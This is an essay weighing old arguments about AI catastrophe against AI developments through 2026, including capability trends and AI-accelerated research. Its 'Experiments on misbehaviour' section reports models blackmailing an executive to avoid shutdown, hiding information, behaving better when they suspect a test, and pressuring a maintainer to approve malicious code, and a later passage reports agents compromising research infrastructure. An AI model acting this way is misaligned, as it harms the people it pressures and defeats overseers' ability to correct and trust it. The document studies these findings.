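The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) points out in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that when you decide what to do, the chance that matters is your chance of making a difference. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) If disaster is 50% likely and your donation has one chance in a quadrillion of preventing it, you are still in Pascal's position. Thornley thinks most people who work on AI safety aren't in that position, because a few companies and officials make the important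 decisions and aren't very hard to reach.

Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, had said much the same during the original debate. He reported that most people in the field thought their chances of affecting the outcome were "entirely macroscopic," like a voter's chance of deciding an election or an extra researcher's chance of bringing forward a cure for malaria. If 10,000 researchers together lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each would lower it on average by one in a million, which for seven billion people is 7,000 expected lives.

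The journalist Dylan Matthews objected in 2015 that nobody could tell whether the chance of success was 10^-15 or 10^-50. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* replies that this confuses deep uncertainty with deep scepticism, and that people who don't know should guess something closer to 50%. The distinction is right, since if you think there is even a 1% chance that the true figure is one in a thousand, your overall estimate must be at least one in 100,000. But the advice to guess closer to 50% goes too far, because someone who knows nothing about a particular lottery still shouldn't expect to win it half the time.

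Balfour's later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, gives Cegłowski's complaint more force than Wiblin allowed. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that humanity will die out unless he buys the stranger a pint. The stranger explains that the brewery also makes vaccines, a plague is coming, and the vaccine plant is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal puts the chance at one in a quadrillion. But the stranger has brought published estimates that ten quadrillion people could live in the future, so the pint would save ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out later anyway and cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, which is still well worth the price of a pint.

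The stranger then points out that every other choice has stakes like these. If Pascal drives to one shop instead of another, he might crash into an envoy who is on the way to sign a peace treaty. Pascal invents an equally silly story about the other shop, but he can't show that the two risks are exactly equal. With stakes this high, the smallest difference between them would determine which shop he should choose. Anyone who reasons from the size of the future alone can justify nearly anything. To recommend work on AI over buying beer, a person needs good reasons to think the work will help, set out in an argument that others can judge.

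### When motives matter

Cegłowski invited his listeners to suspect that the hope of eternal life lay behind the belief in superintelligence. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. In a 2011 paper, Guy Kahane set out its two premises. The first is that a certain cause explains why people hold a belief. The second is that this cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. If both hold, the believers have no good reason for their belief, though it may still be true. For example, someone who expects rain because of a horoscope has no good reason to expect it, but it may still rain.

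Cegłowski offered some evidence for the first premise and almost none for the second. He could have asked whether people who don't hope to live forever find Bostrom's argument less convincing than equally well-informed people who do, but nobody seems to have checked. Gray answered with the old joke that being paranoid doesn't mean they aren't out to get you. That is true, but it isn't evidence of a real threat.

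A speaker's motives, like his reputation, matter most to a listener who can't judge the argument, but they always matter somewhat. If a roofer shows you a photograph of a rotten beam, you can see the rot yourself, but he wants the job and he chose which beam to photograph.

Likewise, a listener who takes Bostrom's conclusion about AI on trust should ask what he and his supporters gain from it, and should ask the same about Brooks's reassurance, since Brooks sold robots. Even a listener who can follow the arguments should wonder what either man has left out. Cegłowski's attention to motives therefore made good sense for the audience he imagined, people who couldn't judge the argument, but it was a poor reason for people who could judge it to stop listening.

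### What each side needed to show

Both sides argued by analogy. The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in the 1960s that an analogy supports a prediction only if the features two cases share are connected, in the case we already understand, with the feature we want to predict. Russell collected some arguments that fail this test in his IEEE Spectrum article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so we needn't worry about superhuman AI. A calculator shares superhuman skill with Bostrom's machine but has no goals, and the danger was supposed to come from the machine's goals. Another is that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none ever will, but people could have said the same about any disaster before it first happened.

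The critics' comparison has the same difficulty. William Miller was wrong because of how he calculated his date, not because his message felt urgent. To justify preferring their reference class, the critics needed to show that Bostrom's method was as unconnected to what machines would do as Miller's was to the end of the world. Cegłowski's remark about string theory was a start, since a long chain of untested reasoning can easily depart from the facts. He would then have needed to list such chains before anyone knew how they turned out, and later count how many ended in a true warning.

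If Rutherford meant what he said publicly, his error was to judge the future of atomic power by the nuclear reactions he knew about. Brooks arguably reasoned the same way when he judged the future of AI by the programs and robots he knew, so the proponents had found a relevant similarity. They still needed to show how often experts who reason this way are wrong, and to include in the count every dismissed technology that never arrived.

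Listing mistaken experts also could not answer the many critics of Bostrom who doubted that a superintelligent machine would want to harm anyone. Rutherford had been wrong about whether atomic energy could be harnessed, but everyone in 1933 could see that an atomic bomb would kill people if it worked.

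## What AI developments up to 2026 show about the claims behind each comparison

In 2014 Rodney Brooks thought that a malevolent AI was probably centuries away. Two years later Maciej Cegłowski said that trained networks gave a machine no way to keep improving itself, and that nobody could study the danger by experiment. Evidence about AI can settle some of these claims, whichever historical comparison a reader prefers.

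### Brooks's centuries and the 2014 survey

Brooks based his estimate on what a malevolent AI would need: a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools better than people's, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them (quoted in Wei 2014, *Human-level AI always 25 years away*). He thought thousands of scientists and engineers would need "most likely, centuries" to achieve all this.

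The survey that MIRI cited that year gave much earlier dates. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had written to the 100 most-cited living AI scientists, and 29 answered. The survey defined human-level AI as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median dates were 2024 for a 10% chance of such a machine and 2050 for a 50% chance. A straight line between those dates gives about a 13% chance by 2026.

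Human-level AI hasn't arrived by that definition, because no AI system can nurse a patient or rewire a house, so neither the survey nor Brooks has strictly been proved wrong. But AI has improved far faster than anyone who expected human-level AI to take centuries had reason to predict.

Kevin Kelly wrote in 2017 that the experts he asked had no measure of intelligence on which to plot exponential growth. Such measures now exist for a narrow but valuable kind of work, and the best known is from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best model managed tasks of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports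 up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with the length doubling about every 3.6 months.

The exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the hours by a factor of 2.3 either way, so 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so this error matters less than it seems to.

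A bigger limitation is that METR's headline figure covers only tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof passed several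 checkers run by independent mathematicians. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Kelly had suggested that people might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, which is harder to believe now that a machine has helped to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

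None of this gives an AI system hands, and Brooks still argues, in an interview quoted in *best thing i read this week*, that a flashy demonstration is weak evidence of how a robot will cope with "messy reality." He may be right about robots. But he had allowed that "other tools" could replace hands, and a machine that writes software has many of those. His example of what programs lacked in 2014 is also out of date, because an ordinary chatbot can now explain why a cat is more like a dog than like a salamander.

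The people who worried about AI didn't foresee this pace either. In 2014 MIRI expected human-level AI even later than the surveyed scientists did. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best models would reach 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. In March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, she called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure was 27 hours, though on harder tasks, so her January guess may have been nearly right.

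### Somewhere to tweak

Cegłowski argued that an intelligence explosion needs a part of the program that a machine can improve repeatedly. He saw "no place to recursively tweak" a trained network, short of retraining it on more data. He compared recursive self-improvement to a surgeon who keeps operating on the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery until he is the greatest surgeon who ever lived.

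Cegłowski was largely right about the networks. AI companies have a model write code, run experiments and monitor the training of the next model, rather than operate on itself. Cegłowski described something like this in his caricature of Bostrom, where a joke-telling robot gets good enough for its designers to take its advice on the next version. The designers then go home for the weekend and the robot carries on alone, which hasn't happened with real models.

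OpenAI measures how much of this work can be done by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026 the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over, rather than from better models.

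The company called its November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, and "jagged" is a fair description. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed about 75% of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models. Kelly predicted minds that would be superhuman at some things and poor at others, and so far he has been right about that. Edward Felten's prediction that machines would overtake people at one thing after another has held up even better.

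The strongest evidence on self-improvement comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, reading internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

- Measured by an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
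- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers.
- METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain it.
- AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

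AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR made a narrower claim, about performance on well-specified tasks.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models get better because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. Doubling that total means reaching four. If computing power still supplies one, algorithms must supply three, so they have to improve three times as fast.

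Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, work and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is √(*L* × *C*), where *L* is the researchers' work and *C* is the computing power for experiments. If *C* grows no faster than before, tripling the rate takes nine times the work. Cotra's range is four to nine, and she raises it to about ten because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve.

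The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same arithmetic makes algorithmic progress 1.8 times as fast and the researchers' work about 3.2 times as fast. The model also supports Kelly's complaint about "thinkism," because in it, thinking nine times as fast only doubles overall progress if the experiments don't speed up too.

The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes on Less Wrong, doubts that AI assistance caused the speedup at all. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody thought coding agents had caused that jump, because they weren't good enough yet. On a capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research group, the leading score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models,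 against 6 for models without reasoning. Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025, and by a similar amount, so perhaps Anthropic was just late to the same improvement.

This is a good objection, and METR partly accepts it, since it thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It attributes the present pace mostly to AI because of evidence it saw inside the company. Nobody else can check that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Szilard asked Fermi to hold back his measurements of graphite for much the same reason.

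So Cegłowski was wrong to think that the way networks are built would keep AI out of AI research. It is less certain whether AI has already doubled the pace of that research. According to OpenAI's September report on the same subject, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The report also says that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Matthew Gray, who answered Cegłowski for MIRI, had based much of his view on a self-improving AI whose ability doubled in weeks rather than years. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months falls between weeks and years, but people were still running the research.

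### Experiments on misbehaviour

Cegłowski called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology." People who quote this tend to drop "given our current technology," which is unfair to him. In 2016 no AI system could read a company's email and form a plan, so there was very little to test.

In June 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested sixteen models from several companies. In one experiment, the model handled email for an invented firm and had instructions to promote American competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict with the model's goal, the models almost always just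 did their work.

This bears on Russell's premise that a capable machine will resist anyone who tries to turn it off. The researchers had not told the models to protect themselves. But they had arranged the story so that blackmail was nearly the only way out, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers may have been following a familiar plot. In one version, they asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it decided the situation was a test.

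A second experiment tested whether training could remove such behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, looked for "covert actions," such as hiding information that a user would need, and then trained the models to reason through written rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the fall may be misleading, because the trained model more often suspected that it was being tested, and the researchers found that models misbehave less when they suspect this. Bostrom had warned of a machine that behaves well only until it no longer needs to. Good test results are less reassuring if a model can recognise tests, though this doesn't prove him right.

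The models have since become more capable and the tests more realistic. Bot Mutiny also reports a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Cegłowski's joke about Stephen Hawking's cat doesn't cover this case, because the model applied pressure through written messages, which a cat can't read.

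These experiments count against Cegłowski's view that a machine able to discuss Shakespeare wouldn't do anything so crude. They fit rather well with his other suggestion, that complex minds have complex motives. The same model can act scrupulously in one conversation and attempt blackmail in the next, unlike the paper-clip maximiser as people described it in 2014. The experiments show that some ingredients of Bostrom's argument can occur in real systems, but they can't show what a superintelligence would do.

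### Who is worried now

The visitors in Cegłowski's story wore robes and lived in a remote compound, but in 2026 some calls to pace or slow AI development came from within the industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

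The term "intelligence explosion" has also spread from mailing lists to the mainstream press. Fortune (2026) uses it to explain what safety experts fear from the companies' plans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk that people lose control.

The public is also uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A concern this common isn't a fringe belief. But the polls are weak evidence about the danger itself, since most respondents are in no position to judge the argument. Nor does popularity distinguish the belief from a religious one, since many religions have had more followers.

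Lanier's version of the comparison has held up better than Cegłowski's. He described priests who served themselves while claiming to serve a god. The people who now warn about AI's power also own the systems, sell access to them and decide how much of the evidence others may read. Anthropic sold shares to the public this autumn. Marc Andreessen suspects that some executives want rules to keep out smaller rivals. His suspicion is at least worth checking, though it applies less well to the 1,100 employees than to their bosses.

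The Szilard comparison has changed as well. Proponents used it to defend a few outsiders against eminent people who dismissed them, but many of those eminent people are now worried. The head of a large AI company resembles the Szilard of 1940 much more than the Szilard of 1933. Nobody would listen to Szilard in 1933, but in 1940 he was helping to build the thing he feared while trying to keep the details from his rivals.

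### Where the critics were right

Cegłowski said that AI was succeeding because companies fed enormous amounts of data into fairly simple networks, and that this would give them a reason to collect all the data they could. He was right about how the next generation of models would work, since companies trained them on a large share of the text on the internet. He was also right about home microphones. In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that let owners of some Echo speakers keep their voice recordings out of its cloud, because its new AI features needed the cloud.

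Lanier had complained that companies took examples from millions of translators without paying or telling them. The makers of chatbots did the same to writers, on a far larger scale. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit by authors. The settlement only partly addresses Lanier's complaint, because the payment was for downloading pirated copies, and the judge had ruled that training a model on books the company had bought was lawful.

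As for power, Sam Altman, whom Cegłowski had singled out, now runs OpenAI. The companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. A forecaster quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says they can run these models with roughly 10,000 times the computing power that the public uses. Outsiders learn how fast the work is going when a company gives them access.

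Cegłowski had presented these problems as the real ones and superintelligence as a distraction from them. The problems and superintelligence now seem connected, because a company that controls a machine able to speed up its own research has more power over everyone else, and outsiders find it harder to check whether the machine is safe.

### Whether a catastrophe follows

AI capabilities clearly advanced sooner than Brooks, Cegłowski and Kelly expected, but whether they will lead to disaster is still unsettled. METR thinks Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

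So far people have been able to correct what went wrong. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. A critic can fairly count this as evidence against Bostrom's fear that there would be only one chance.

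OpenAI's restriction on its Astra model is less reassuring. In August the company limited work on the model because of its possible hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% over the following week, but researchers shifted work to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The company also says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that fully improves itself.

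Faster AI progress leaves less time to correct faults. If engineers need three months to understand a fault, and models improve at twice the old rate, the models will advance as much in that time as they used to in six months. AI systems might also speed up the safety work, as OpenAI hopes. In 2014, MIRI estimated that the safety problem would need several decades of careful preparation, and only twelve years have passed since then.
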